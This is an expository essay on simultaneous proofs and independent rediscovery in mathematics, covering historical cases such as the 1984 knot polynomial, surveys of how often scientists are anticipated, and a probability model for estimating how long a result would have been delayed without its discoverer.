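# Simultaneous proofs and independent rediscovery in mathematics

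## What it means to prove the same theorem independently

Two mathematicians sometimes prove the same theorem without knowing of each other's work. The second proof may come in the same week as the first or a century later. Historians and sociologists of science call this multiple discovery, and many of the best-known cases are in mathematics, including the independent development of calculus by Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz. People who study it ask how often it happens, in which kinds of mathematics, and what it implies about how much any one mathematician's work matters.

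Knot theory provides a compact example. In late September and early October 1984, the editors of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* received four research announcements within a few days, each describing the same new polynomial. It can be computed from a drawing of a knot and is an invariant, meaning that it stays the same however the knot is deformed. If two drawings give different polynomials, they therefore show different knots. The editors judged that the four groups had worked completely independently, and nobody tried to settle who was first. The editors would have published any one of the announcements had it arrived alone. Instead they published a joint paper, *A New Polynomial Invariant of Knots and Links*, by Freyd, Yetter and colleagues (1985), in which each group sketches its own proof.

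James Alexander published a polynomial invariant of knots in 1928. Oddly, nobody found the more general one for fifty-six years, and then four groups found it in one season. Jim Hoste, one of the six authors, also credits a Polish pair on the web page *HOMFLY*, which would make five groups. They found it at the same time partly because they all started from the work of Vaughan Jones, who had just discovered a different invariant, so it is not clear how independent they were. It is also not clear that they all did the same thing, because Peter Freyd and David Yetter worked by rewriting strings of symbols while Adrian Ocneanu used an algebra built out of braids.

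### Conjectures, theorems and frameworks

When the odd numbers are added in order, the first four totals are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which are all squares. The guess that this pattern goes on for ever is a conjecture, a precise statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A proof derives the statement from accepted facts and covers every case. One proof uses a square of dots. Each new odd number is exactly enough to add a border along two sides, so three dots turn a 1-by-1 square into a 2-by-2 one, and five more make it 3-by-3. Another uses the fact that the first *n* odd numbers run from 1 to 2*n* − 1, so their average is *n* and their total is *n* × *n*. Either proof turns the conjecture into a theorem.

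A definition fixes what a word means ("a whole number is odd if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1"). It is neither true nor false, though it can be more or less useful. A framework is a set of new definitions and methods that makes new questions possible. Set theory, which Georg Cantor founded in 1874, is the usual example. Before Cantor, mathematicians had no exact way to ask whether a line has more points than there are whole numbers, because nobody had defined "more" for infinite collections. A posed problem, such as any conjecture, is a question that somebody has stated precisely enough for people to agree on what would count as an answer.

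### Multiples, singletons and rediscoveries

The sociologist Robert Merton used the word "multiple" for a result that two or more people or groups reach independently. A singleton is a result with only one known discoverer. It may have had others, since mathematicians who find their result already in print usually leave their own work unpublished.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, counted two rather different events as multiples. One is the simultaneous proof, which its author completes before news of the first proof could have arrived. The other is rediscovery, in which someone finds anew a result that has been around for years, often in print. (Merton noted that the idea of multiples had itself been through this, with writers rediscovering it for at least a century and a half and hardly taking it further.)

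Some results are both proved simultaneously and rediscovered. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) surveys such cases, including the classification of the semiregular tilings, patterns that cover the plane with two or more kinds of regular polygon and look alike at every corner. Johannes Kepler classified them in 1619. An obscure Paul Robin did so again in France in 1887, followed by the Scottish mathematician Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and the Italian entomologist Alfredo Andreini in 1907. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations, the ways of rearranging a finite set of objects. Peter Neumann later pointed out that most of the theorem was in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan, so their simultaneous proofs were also rediscoveries.

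### When two discoveries count as the same

Independent discoveries can have the same statement, proof idea, definition or whole theory. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin both proved the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below a given number. Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman also used the same proof idea when, around 1980, they each applied the same inequality from geometry to prove a 1926 conjecture of Bartel van der Waerden. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov arrived at the same definition, which measures the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Newton and Leibniz are supposed to have found the same whole theory, calculus.

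People who prove the same theorem may not prove it the same way. The 1984 knot theorists all had the same statement, but their proofs seem to fall into two pairs. Hoste argued by induction on the number of crossings in the drawing, as did Raymond Lickorish and Kenneth Millett. Freyd and Yetter first turned the knot into a braid, as did Ocneanu.

Some levels are also easier to check than others. When two people settle the same conjecture, there is little doubt that they have proved the same statement. Deciding whether two people developed the same theory takes judgement. Newton came to the calculus from astronomy and Leibniz from infinitesimals, and a historian may count one theory or two depending on how much difference they are willing to overlook.

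Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, use a loose standard to search citation records for multiples. They treat two papers as equivalent if both displace the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cite the new paper without citing the older work it drew on, above all its most-cited reference. By this test Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 are a multiple, because both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness. To support the test, Li and colleagues report that a strongly displacing paper shares a field label with its most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent by chance. But the labels are as broad as "discrete mathematics", and two papers in discrete mathematics seldom prove the same thing. A better reason for pairing Church with Turing is that both answered David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could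 decide every statement of formal logic. Their definitions of "mechanical procedure" look nothing alike but cover exactly the same functions.

The standard can therefore determine the result of a count. Someone who requires word-for-word agreement will find plenty of duplicate theorems but almost no duplicate theories, whatever really happened, and will find duplicates nearly everywhere if they instead accept a common ancestor and a common topic.

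### Degrees of independence

At one extreme, the discoverers have no contact. The Bernoulli numbers are a sequence of fractions that appear in the formulas for sums of squares, cubes and higher powers. Takakazu Seki's book containing them was published in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli's was published in Switzerland in 1713. Both men were dead by then, so the publication dates are a poor guide to who had the idea first, and Whitty suggests that a family quarrel may have delayed Bernoulli's book. Historians who have looked for a way the idea could have passed between the two men think the discoveries were independent.

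Independent discoverers usually have at least a literature in common. Egorychev and Falikman could both read the proof of a weaker result that Marvin Marcus and Morris Newman had published some twenty years earlier, and both used an inequality that had been in print since the 1930s. The knot theorists of 1984 shared at least a literature too, and perhaps slightly more, since Freyd and colleagues thank Jones for communicating his results to them.

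People who share a seminar or a department are closer still. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson were at the same institution and in close touch when they both proved that in a finite number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, the order of multiplication never matters. According to Whitty, Dickson's proof was slightly earlier and better, though the theorem is named after Wedderburn.

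A person may also know nothing about a solution except that it exists. In 1696 Johann Bernoulli announced that he had found the curve down which a bead slides fastest from one point to a lower one, and challenged other mathematicians to find it. Newton, Leibniz and Johann's brother Jacob all did. Knowing that a solution exists removes the worry that the problem is hopeless, which is a common reason for giving up.

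The more two discoverers share, the less one can infer from their agreement. If two colleagues prove a theorem within weeks of each other, both proofs may stem from one conversation, without which the theorem might have gone unproved for decades. That explanation is much less plausible for Seki and Bernoulli. Sometimes nobody can establish how independent two discoveries were. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proved a theorem about finite groups that Évariste Galois had found slightly earlier, and Cauchy quite possibly knew of Galois's result.

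### Merton's hypothesis and the case for singletons

In a 1961 paper, Merton proposed from the frequency of multiples that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. The essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* discusses this paper. On this view, it is the singleton that needs explaining. The usual explanation is pre-emption, in which rivals who would have reached a result themselves stop working on it once it is in print. John Hedley Brooke, writing in the *London Review of Books*, thinks one of Merton's more plausible arguments is that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which would be strange if they did not believe that somebody else was close behind.

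Merton held that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" only when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He admitted that nobody knew how many investigators are enough, because the record mostly omits those who tried and failed. He also thought genius mattered, because a scientist of genius does alone what many lesser scientists would otherwise have done between them, each finding a part.

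The opposing view is that some discoveries would have come much later, or in a very different form, without one particular person. In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* (2024), John Wentworth asked readers of the web forum LessWrong for discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. His first candidate was Claude Shannon's information theory, the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry. The nearest earlier work he knew of was twenty years older and contained none of the core ideas, and nobody seemed to have come much closer in between. Readers added Cantor's set theory and Galois's work on equations.

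Twenty quiet years are suggestive but not conclusive. One reply to Wentworth objected that Shannon's field may have been ripe, and that news travelled fast enough to stop any competitor from publishing. It added that a singleton is hard to verify unless the discovery was then neglected for a long time, as Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity were. News of a neglected discovery doesn't pre-empt other researchers, so we can see how long the second discoverer takes. Several people eventually found Mendel's laws again, which supports Merton, but the delay of more than thirty years supports his opponents about as much.

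Without a time limit, Merton's hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute, since any history is compatible with the claim that someone would eventually have found the result. A more useful question is how much later the result would have arrived without its actual discoverer. This interval, called the counterfactual delay, can be a week or a century, and Merton and the defenders of genius disagree largely about which lengths are common.

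### A narrower claim

Mathematicians may often duplicate solutions to posed problems but rarely duplicate frameworks, a claim that the historical record can test. A famous conjecture gets many people working on the same problem, and all of them can tell when they have solved it. Nobody was trying to create set theory before Cantor, because the questions it answers did not yet exist in a usable form. Someone equally talented who had read the same work could easily have gone in another direction.

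The claim is about frequencies, so the calculus alone does not refute it, and neither does a single conjecture with only one proof. A more serious difficulty is that duplicate theories are harder to recognise than duplicate theorems, which would by itself produce some of the predicted pattern. The knot polynomial of 1984 raises a different difficulty. It was a new definition, together with a theorem that the definition makes sense, and no famous conjecture had led mathematicians to look for it. But once Jones's invariant was known, the resemblance between its formula and Alexander's made the problem almost explicit.

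Independence matters to the value of a discovery because a result that others would soon have reached adds only the time saved. If a theorem is worth *v* a year to its users and would otherwise have arrived *D* years later, its discoverer has added roughly *v* × *D*. If Hoste had worked on something else in 1984, knot theorists would still have had the same polynomial in the same week, but not his proof, which was close to Lickorish and Millett's. They would have lost more without Ocneanu, who connected the polynomial to a well-developed branch of algebra. Without Jones, there might have been no polynomial to generalise that year.

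Wentworth wanted the list for this reason. He argued that people who hope to make a large difference with their research should study singular discoveries, not multiples. The advice matters to researchers in agent foundations because they have to choose between solving problems that others have already posed and looking for new definitions. Their field is the mathematical and philosophical study of reasoning, decisions and goals in idealised agents, and they pursue it to help make AI safe.

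But a short delay can still cause a large loss. Another argument in the same discussion rests on three assumptions: science makes one important discovery a year, each depends on the one before, and each is worth a billion dollars a year. Under these assumptions, making one discovery a year early also brings every later one forward, which adds a billion dollars in every following year. As Merton pointed out, a second discovery is not necessarily a waste either, because publishing a result does not ensure that anyone takes it in. Jordan's theorem had been in print for more than a century when O'Nan and Scott proved it again, and other mathematicians began to use it only after that.

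## How often it happens: lists, surveys and what they leave out

The usual evidence that multiples are common is a list of them. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas compiled the best-known list in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), with 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor. Forty years later Merton put the number of recorded cases in the thousands.

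Mathematicians have made lists of their own. In 1979 Frank Harary published four pages of reminiscences with about a dozen cases from graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. He thought independent discovery "is probably more the rule than the exception", at least in a field growing as fast as graph theory. Whitty quotes this remark and lists roughly twenty cases from a wider range of mathematics.

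Both lists include a theorem about which networks can be drawn on flat paper without crossing lines. Around 1930 Kazimierz Kuratowski proved that every network can be drawn this way unless it contains a version of one of two small networks. One is five points with a line between every pair, and the other comes from the old puzzle of connecting three houses to gas, water and electricity. Orrin Frink and Paul Smith found the same theorem in the United States but published only a one-line abstract. According to Whitty, Lev Pontryagin and Pavel Alexandrov in Moscow and Karl Menger in Vienna also knew the result. The number of independent discoveries therefore ranges from one to four, depending on how much written evidence one requires.

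It can also be unclear what counts as discovering a theorem. The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the maximum flow through a network equals the capacity of its tightest bottleneck. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported it in 1954, and Anton Kotzig included a restricted version in a doctoral thesis in Bratislava in 1956. That same year, Claude Shannon and colleagues remarked that communication engineers seemed to have accepted the theorem without proof for some time. Anyone compiling a list has to decide whether to include those engineers.

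The gaps between discoveries in Whitty's survey vary widely. Thomas Clausen and Karl von Staudt both found a rule for the denominators of the Bernoulli numbers in 1840, and Srinivasa Ramanujan found it again in 1911. Some seventeenth-century scholars, notably Paul Guldin, rediscovered theorems about volumes and surface areas that Pappus had found around AD 300. A gap that long is possible only when the later discoverer hasn't heard of the earlier work, so we can't use these dates to estimate how long a result would typically have been delayed if its first discoverer hadn't found it.

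About sixteen of Whitty's twenty or so cases are theorems. Two are definitions (the Bernoulli numbers and Kolmogorov's measure of complexity), one is a conjecture, and only the calculus is a whole theory. These proportions are no evidence that mathematicians duplicate theorems more than frameworks, because Whitty chose to concentrate on theorems. He thought one could describe individual results and their proofs more precisely than whole bodies of theory.

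### Why a list gives no rate

In his research review *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy points out that such lists prove only that multiples are possible. Calculating a rate also requires the number of results that could have been multiples. If graph theorists had proved 500 theorems by 1979, Harary's dozen cases would be 2.4 per cent of them, and if they had proved 5,000, 0.24 per cent. For a dozen cases to make independent discovery "the rule", graph theory would have to contain fewer than twenty-four theorems. Harary presumably believed that most cases never come to light.

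That belief has some merit. Frink and Smith's one-line abstract would have been easy to miss, and many people in their position publish nothing. Whitty adds that mathematicians tactfully overlook simultaneous discoveries because they consider priority disputes to be in poor taste. So a list can leave out most of the multiples as well as nearly all the singletons, and it is hard to tell which omission is worse.

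One can try to estimate the missing cases from the number of people who discovered each result. Suppose discoverers are spread over potential discoveries at random, like raindrops over paving stones. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is *m* discoverers per potential discovery, then for every result with two discoverers there should be *m*/3 results with three and 2/*m* with only one. A complete list with one triple for every three doubles would imply that *m* is 1 and that about 42 per cent of the results found were multiples, meaning that more than one person discovered them. With one triple for every sixty doubles, *m* would be 0.05 and about 2.5 per cent would be multiples.

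The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, reports that a Poisson distribution fits the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas very well. He took this as evidence that luck plays a large part in discovery, and that nobody makes a large proportion of the discoveries that are possible at a given time. In a second study, of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he again found the most support for chance, followed by the spirit of the times and then genius.

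But Simonton also concluded that the lists may greatly undercount multiples, particularly those with few discoverers, so estimating *m* from them is risky. If doubles go missing more often than triples, the ratio of triples to doubles on a list is too high, and so is any estimate of how common multiples are that is based on it, even if the model fits the list well.

### Asking the scientists

Another approach is to choose scientists at random and ask whether it has happened to them. In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom sent a questionnaire to mathematicians, statisticians, physicists, chemists and biologists at American universities that offered graduate degrees. He telephoned the people who didn't reply. In all, 1,947 people answered, which was 89 per cent of the sample.

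Hagstrom (1974), in *Competition in Science*, reported that more than 60 per cent of the scientists surveyed had at some time been "anticipated", meaning that another scientist had published their discovery first. Clancy gives the figure as 63 per cent, with 16 per cent saying it had happened more than once. Unlike the lists, the survey also includes scientists who had never been anticipated.

The figure of 16 per cent for scientists anticipated more than once is oddly low. If anticipation happened at random, at the same average rate for everyone, and 37 per cent had never experienced it, about 26 per cent should have experienced it more than once. Differences in risk between scientists should push that figure higher, and Hagstrom found that those most at risk were the ones who published a lot and whose work others often cited. Perhaps people remember one painful episode and forget the rest,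 or choose less crowded topics after the first.

Scientists are not very reliable witnesses on this subject. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biographer describes a scientist as indifferent to priority, a priority dispute will probably appear a few pages later. Ernest Jones wrote that Sigmund Freud was never interested in questions of priority, but Merton and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud showed an interest in them. This unreliability could bias survey answers in either direction. Some respondents may prefer not to mention that somebody beat them, while others may count a vague idea they never worked out as a discovery they lost to someone else.

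The survey also counts simultaneous proofs and rediscoveries together. A mathematician could truthfully report having been anticipated whether a rival had published the theorem a month earlier or it had appeared in a book from 1870.

The most useful question for estimating a rate was "How concerned are you that you might be anticipated in your current research?" Respondents could choose one of four levels of concern, from "not at all" to "very", or answer that it had already happened. According to Clancy, 1.2 per cent said it had.

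In *For Money or Glory?*, Hong and Walsh (2008) reanalysed Hagstrom's data and reported some fields separately. Of the 275 mathematicians who answered the question, 60 per cent were at least slightly concerned about being anticipated, including any who already had been. The figures were 63 per cent for experimental biologists and 68 per cent for physicists. Forty-five per cent of mathematicians did not feel safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work. Mathematicians were evidently about as worried as the other two groups, though worry is a poor measure of how often anticipation occurs.

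Hong and Walsh compared these answers with those from a 1998 survey, in which 68 per cent of mathematicians were at least slightly concerned. Only 38 mathematicians answered that survey, so the increase among them could easily be due to chance. Across the three fields, most of the rise in concern came from experimental biology.

These numbers somewhat weaken Merton's argument from scientists' worry about priority. More than half of the scientists worried about being anticipated in their current research, while about one in eighty reported that this had already happened. That doesn't make the worry irrational, since a small risk on each project adds up over a career, but we can't infer from widespread worry that most discoveries have a second discoverer on the way.

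### From the survey to a rate per project

Clancy uses the 1.2 per cent to estimate the risk of being anticipated over a whole project. Survey respondents are at all stages of their research, so on average they are about halfway through a project. If the risk is constant while the project lasts, 1.2 per cent is the risk for the first half, and the risk for the whole is about twice that, or in Clancy's words "on the order of 2.5%".

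The estimate is based on only about 23 people, which is 1.2 per cent of the 1,947 respondents, assuming they all answered the question. With so few people, sampling error alone would allow a rate per project anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.5 per cent. For the 275 mathematicians, 1.2 per cent is about three people, so a separate rate for them would mean little even if we knew how many gave this answer.

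The calculation also treats each respondent as having one current project. Someone with three projects has three chances of being anticipated, so if three projects were typical, the rate per project would be about a third as high.

I think a bias in the other direction is in principle more serious than either of these, because it comes from the wording of the question.

Hagstrom's survey asked scientists about their current research, so it missed those who had dropped a project after a rival published first and moved on to work that nobody had anticipated yet. Scientists often do this, so the 1.2 per cent figure is too low.

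The career figures allow a rough check, if we treat all scientists and all projects alike. At 2.5 per cent per project, a scientist would need to work on about 39 projects to have a 63 per cent chance of being anticipated at least once. That is a lot for a typical academic, and many of the scientists were presumably still young. At 5 per cent, 20 projects would be enough. This suggests Clancy's figure is more likely too low than too high. A range of 2 to 5 per cent seems reasonable for the four sciences together, but mathematics may fall outside it, since Hagstrom found that rates differed between disciplines.

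Structural biology provides a comparison that doesn't depend on memory. Researchers who work out a protein's shape deposit it in a shared data bank, usually in confidence until they publish, so the records include teams that finished second. Clancy reports that Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found independent discovery for 2.9 per cent of proteins deposited from 1999 to 2017. This is close to the 2.5 per cent from Hagstrom's survey. Some of the agreement may be luck, because Hill and Stein counted teams working on closely related proteins, while Hagstrom let his respondents decide what counted as the same discovery.

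The rate can be far lower under a stricter test. The American patent office used to hold a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of about 0.02 per cent. All of these rates are averages over mostly unremarkable work, and Clancy expects a higher rate for ideas that people can see will be important.

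### Finding what is already in print

A rediscovery rate is harder to obtain, because someone has to notice that the result is old. Patent examiners check for this as part of their job. When rejecting applications filed between 2008 and 2017 for lack of novelty, they cited about 14 per cent of 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Many of those applications overlapped only partly with the older patent, and applicants could rescue them by narrowing their claims. Allowing for this, Clancy estimates that later applicants reinvented at most 8 per cent of patented inventions over a decade.

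He doesn't put much weight on the number. Some of the applicants had probably seen the older patent and were trying to get a slightly altered copy past the examiner, which would make 8 per cent too high. Others will have searched the register, found their idea there and given up without applying, which would make it too low. Early publication prevents some of the duplication, but most of it remains. When the patent office began to publish applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted the patent, the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent.

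Mathematicians have the same trouble searching their literature, and perhaps more, because a theorem can appear in different notation or as a step in the proof of something else. Referees also turn down papers because the result is already known, but journals don't normally publish those decisions, so historians mostly know about the rediscoveries that reached print. They know about Ramanujan's version of the 1840 theorem because it appeared, without a proof, in his first published paper.

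## A probability model of coinciding proofs

A count of duplicated results doesn't show how long each one would have taken to arrive without its discoverer. Estimating that requires a model of how proofs arrive over time. *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (2011), by the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan, gives a simple one. Lipton was puzzled that a problem could stay open for decades and then be solved by two people at almost the same time. He could have understood it if one of them had merely heard that the other had succeeded, but as far as he knew this hadn't happened in his examples. Regan found it less mysterious, because random events often bunch together.

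### Proofs at a constant rate

The model treats proofs of a theorem as random arrivals. Its main quantity is the discovery rate *h*, at which people other than the first prover would find a proof. If *h* is 0.05 a year, they would find one every 20 years on average. Lipton and Regan assume that *h* is constant, so a theorem gets no easier with time, and that one person's success doesn't affect anyone else's chances.

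In this model, a second proof counts as independent if it comes within a window *u* after the first, where *u* is the time that news of the first proof takes to spread. If the window is divided into *n* short pieces, each has a chance of about *hu*/*n* of containing a proof, so the chance that none does is about (1 − *hu*/*n*)^*n*. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−*hu*), so the chance of at least one more proof within the window is 1 − e^(−*hu*).

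In their example, news takes three months to spread (*u* = 0.25 years), and other researchers would find one proof every 20 years on average (*h* = 0.05 a year). Then *hu* is 0.0125, and the formula gives a 1.24 per cent chance of a duplicate. When *hu* is this small, the chance is almost equal to *hu*.

The rate is the sum of the individual rates of everyone who might find a proof, assuming they search independently. *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes a similar theorem for an automated search that runs in parallel branches. If *K* branches have similar, small chances of success in each round, the expected time to the first success is roughly 1/*K* of the time with one branch. Likewise, 100 mathematicians who would each need 2,000 years on average have a joint rate of 0.05 a year. With 200 mathematicians, the rate would double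 and the chance of a duplicate would nearly double. This is one reason to expect more duplicate proofs of famous conjectures, which more people try to prove, than of obscure ones.

To get a figure for real theorems, Lipton and Regan took five famous ones with two provers each, including the prime number theorem and van der Waerden's conjecture. They used the time from the clear statement of each problem to its solution as an estimate of 1/*h*. These times ranged from 6 to 53 years and averaged about 27, which they rounded to 25. They allowed a whole year for *u* because mathematicians tend to be generous about sharing credit. With these values, about 1 in 25 prominent theorems should have a second independent prover.

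With only five waits to estimate from, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 85 years even if the model is right, which would put the share of duplicates between about 1 and 7 per cent. The choice of theorems is also a problem, since all five were duplicates. If some theorems have higher rates than others, duplicates will mostly be those with high rates, and the 4 per cent estimate will be too high for prominent theorems in general.

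Lipton nevertheless thought this estimate too low, because coincidences seemed to make up more than 1 in 25 of the big results in the fields he knew best. He and Regan wondered whether they should count a year on both sides of a proof, which would roughly double the probability. But that would measure the share of proofs that belong to a pair, not the share of theorems proved twice. If 4 theorems in 100 have two proofs and the rest have one, there are 104 proofs, of which 8, or 7.7 per cent, belong to a pair.

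Whitty calls the model "tongue-in-cheek", and Regan accepted the description. The model is still useful because its assumptions are explicit enough for us to see which one fails.

### When a problem becomes easier

Several readers objected to the constant rate. In a reply to Lipton and Regan, Andy Parrish pointed out that nobody could have found one of their five theorems, about what computers can do with very little memory, before mathematicians defined computation. Each later advance in the field raised what he called the "communal propensity" to find it. Another reader mentioned Hilbert's question about a mechanical procedure for logic. Hilbert posed it in 1928, but Church and Turing could answer it only after Gödel's work of 1931.

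The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers made much the same objection and called the assumption of independence "obviously wrong". A problem usually goes from hopeless to reasonable because someone has proved other results that provide better tools. His example was the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional spaces that became substantially easier after work by Richard Hamilton. That work made a duplicate proof much more likely, even though only one person found a proof.

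A constant rate makes the events that puzzled Lipton very improbable. A high *h* makes a duplicate likely but a long wait unlikely, and a low *h* does the reverse. The chance that a problem stays open for at least 20 years and then gets two proofs within a year of each other is e^(−20*h*) × (1 − e^(−*h*)), which is at most 1.8 per cent for any value of *h*.

If the rate can change, only its value just after the first proof matters. With *h* = 0.04 a year and a one-year window, the chance of a duplicate is 4 per cent. If a new method then raises *h* to 2 a year, so that other people would find a proof every six months on average, the chance rises to 39 per cent, even with a three-month window.

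The long wait before the new method is then a misleading guide to the chance of a duplicate after it. Suppose a problem was practically impossible for 50 years, until a new method raised *h* to 2 a year. Estimating *h* from the 50-year wait, as Lipton and Regan did, would give 0.02 a year and a 0.5 per cent chance of a duplicate within three months, when the correct figure is about eighty times higher.

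Such jumps still happen. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. The proof used tools from a distant branch of number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), related techniques solved other important problems within a few days. Four mathematicians later used such techniques to disprove a version of the old conjecture that any set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products.

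A new prover can also raise the rate without a new method. Gowers reports in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. Once a model can do that, *h* is high for every such problem that more than one person thinks to give it.

### What waiting times can show

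Data on how long conjectures stay open have not settled the matter. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of them settled. They could not reject a constant rate of 0.01 a year, which means an average wait of 100 years. But other distributions fitted about as well, and they concluded that the growing number of mathematicians "essentially hides the true distribution". They also thought the list was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to prove.

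Asya Bergal of the research group AI Impacts fitted a similar list in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* and found a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half the conjectures were still open after that long. This corresponds to an average wait of 169 years. Bergal warned that people may remember a conjecture because it was unusually hard, which would make the waits on any such list too long.

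Taken at face value, these rates imply that only about 1 per cent of conjectures, or 0.6 per cent on Bergal's figures, should get a second proof within a year of the first. Even perfect data on waiting times could not establish this. Suppose that for each conjecture a suitable new method turns up at random, once a century on average, and that *h* then jumps from nearly zero to 2 a year. Nearly all the waiting would be for the method, so the waits would look almost exactly like those from a constant rate of 0.01 a year. Yet 39 per cent of the conjectures would get a second proof within three months of the first, compared with 0.25 per cent at the constant rate.

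### From coincidences to delays

The duplicates themselves are better evidence about *h*. If a share *p* of results get a second proof within the window, then *p* = 1 − e^(−*hu*). Rearranging gives *h* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*u*, where ln is the natural logarithm. At a constant rate the next proof takes 1/*h* on average, so the expected counterfactual delay is

1/*h* = −*u* / ln(1 − *p*).

For small *p* this is close to *u*/*p*. With a one-year window, the average delay is about 33 years if 3 per cent of results have duplicates, and about 9.5 years if 10 per cent do. Half of the delays would be shorter than 0.69 times the average, which is 23 years in the first case and 6.6 years in the second.

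The formula doesn't depend on how long the problem has already been open, because at a constant rate past failures don't change the chance of a proof in the years ahead. In 2012, Hisano and Sornette used their rate of 0.01 a year to forecast whether anyone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. This is the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. They got 41 per cent, which is the chance over all 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook published the paper that introduced the problem. But because the problem was still open in 2012, only the remaining 12 years count, and for those the same rate gives only 11 per cent.

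Clancy used reasoning equivalent to the delay formula to ask whether someone else would have found relativity if Albert Einstein had died in childhood. If the chance that another person publishes an idea is 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it is 67 per cent. Clancy concluded that the odds are against anyone else finding a typical idea within two decades. At 10 per cent a year, which he thought possible for important ideas, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea in 20 years falls to 12 per cent.

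These answers depend heavily on the window. Clancy assumed that a project takes a year, and noted that if it takes two, the chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. But his 2.9 per cent figure for proteins comes from a much shorter window. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) count a race when a second team deposits its structure before the data bank releases the first team's, usually two to six months after the first team deposited it.

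| Share duplicated | Window | Expected delay | Chance that nobody finds it in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 year | 49 years | 67% |
| 3% | 2 years | 66 years | 74% |
| 3% | 1 year | 33 years | 54% |
| 3% | 4 months | 11 years | 16% |
| 10% | 1 year | 9.5 years | 12% |

With a window of four months, the protein data suggest a delay of 11 years and odds of about five to one that another team would solve the structure within 20 years. This reverses Clancy's conclusion, at least for proteins. Structural biology is probably more like solving posed problems than building frameworks, since Hill and Stein describe its discoveries as solutions with "one right answer".

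### Why an average misleads

The calculation also treats all ideas alike, as Clancy acknowledged. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of results have a rate of 0.9 a year and the other 95 per cent have a rate of 0.001. Within a year, 59 per cent of the high-rate results get a duplicate, which is 3 per cent of all results. The low-rate results add 0.1 per cent, so the total is still about 3 per cent, and the formula again gives a delay of a little over 30 years.

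No result in this example has an expected delay close to that. The expected delay is about one year for the high-rate results and a thousand years for the rest. Without their discoverers, 93 per cent of all the results would still be missing after 20 years, whereas assuming a uniform rate gives 54 per cent. The formula goes wrong because nearly all the duplicates come from the small high-rate group and so provide almost no information about the other 95 per cent of results.

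The ratio of triples to doubles can distinguish the two situations. If every result had the rate that gives 3 per cent duplicates in a year, there would be about one triple for every 65 doubles. In the mixed example there would be about three for every seven. A result with four discoverers, like the knot polynomial of 1984, would be very unlikely if all rates were equal and low, but is unsurprising for a result with a high rate. The published lists undercount doubles, though, so we can't infer the mixture directly from them.

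Structural biology provides direct evidence of unequal rates. Hill and Stein (*Race to the Bottom*, 2024) argue that the most promising projects attract the most competitors. Clancy notes that in their data, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. He infers that the central discoveries would still be made without any one discoverer, but that many peripheral ones would not. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance people see only afterwards, since few others are looking for them.

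The geometer William Thurston described a similar difference within mathematics. He wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that when a group of mathematicians advances with a shared set of ideas, some theorems lie in its path and one person or another will "almost inevitably" prove them. His own geometrization conjecture, which says that every three-dimensional space of a certain kind breaks up into pieces with standard geometries, was not in any group's path. It went against the trends of the previous 30 years, and topologists needed time just to understand it. We could not estimate how long that conjecture would have taken without Thurston by counting duplicates among the theorems in a group's path.

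### How discoverers affect each other's rates

The delay formula assumes that, without the actual discoverer, everyone else would have gone on at the same rate. That is doubtful when the proofs have a common cause. Merton argued that even scientists who are far apart respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". If a new method has raised *h* to 2 a year, losing one prover delays the theorem by about six months, but losing the person who found the method could delay it by decades. The number of duplicate proofs does not show how long that second delay would be.

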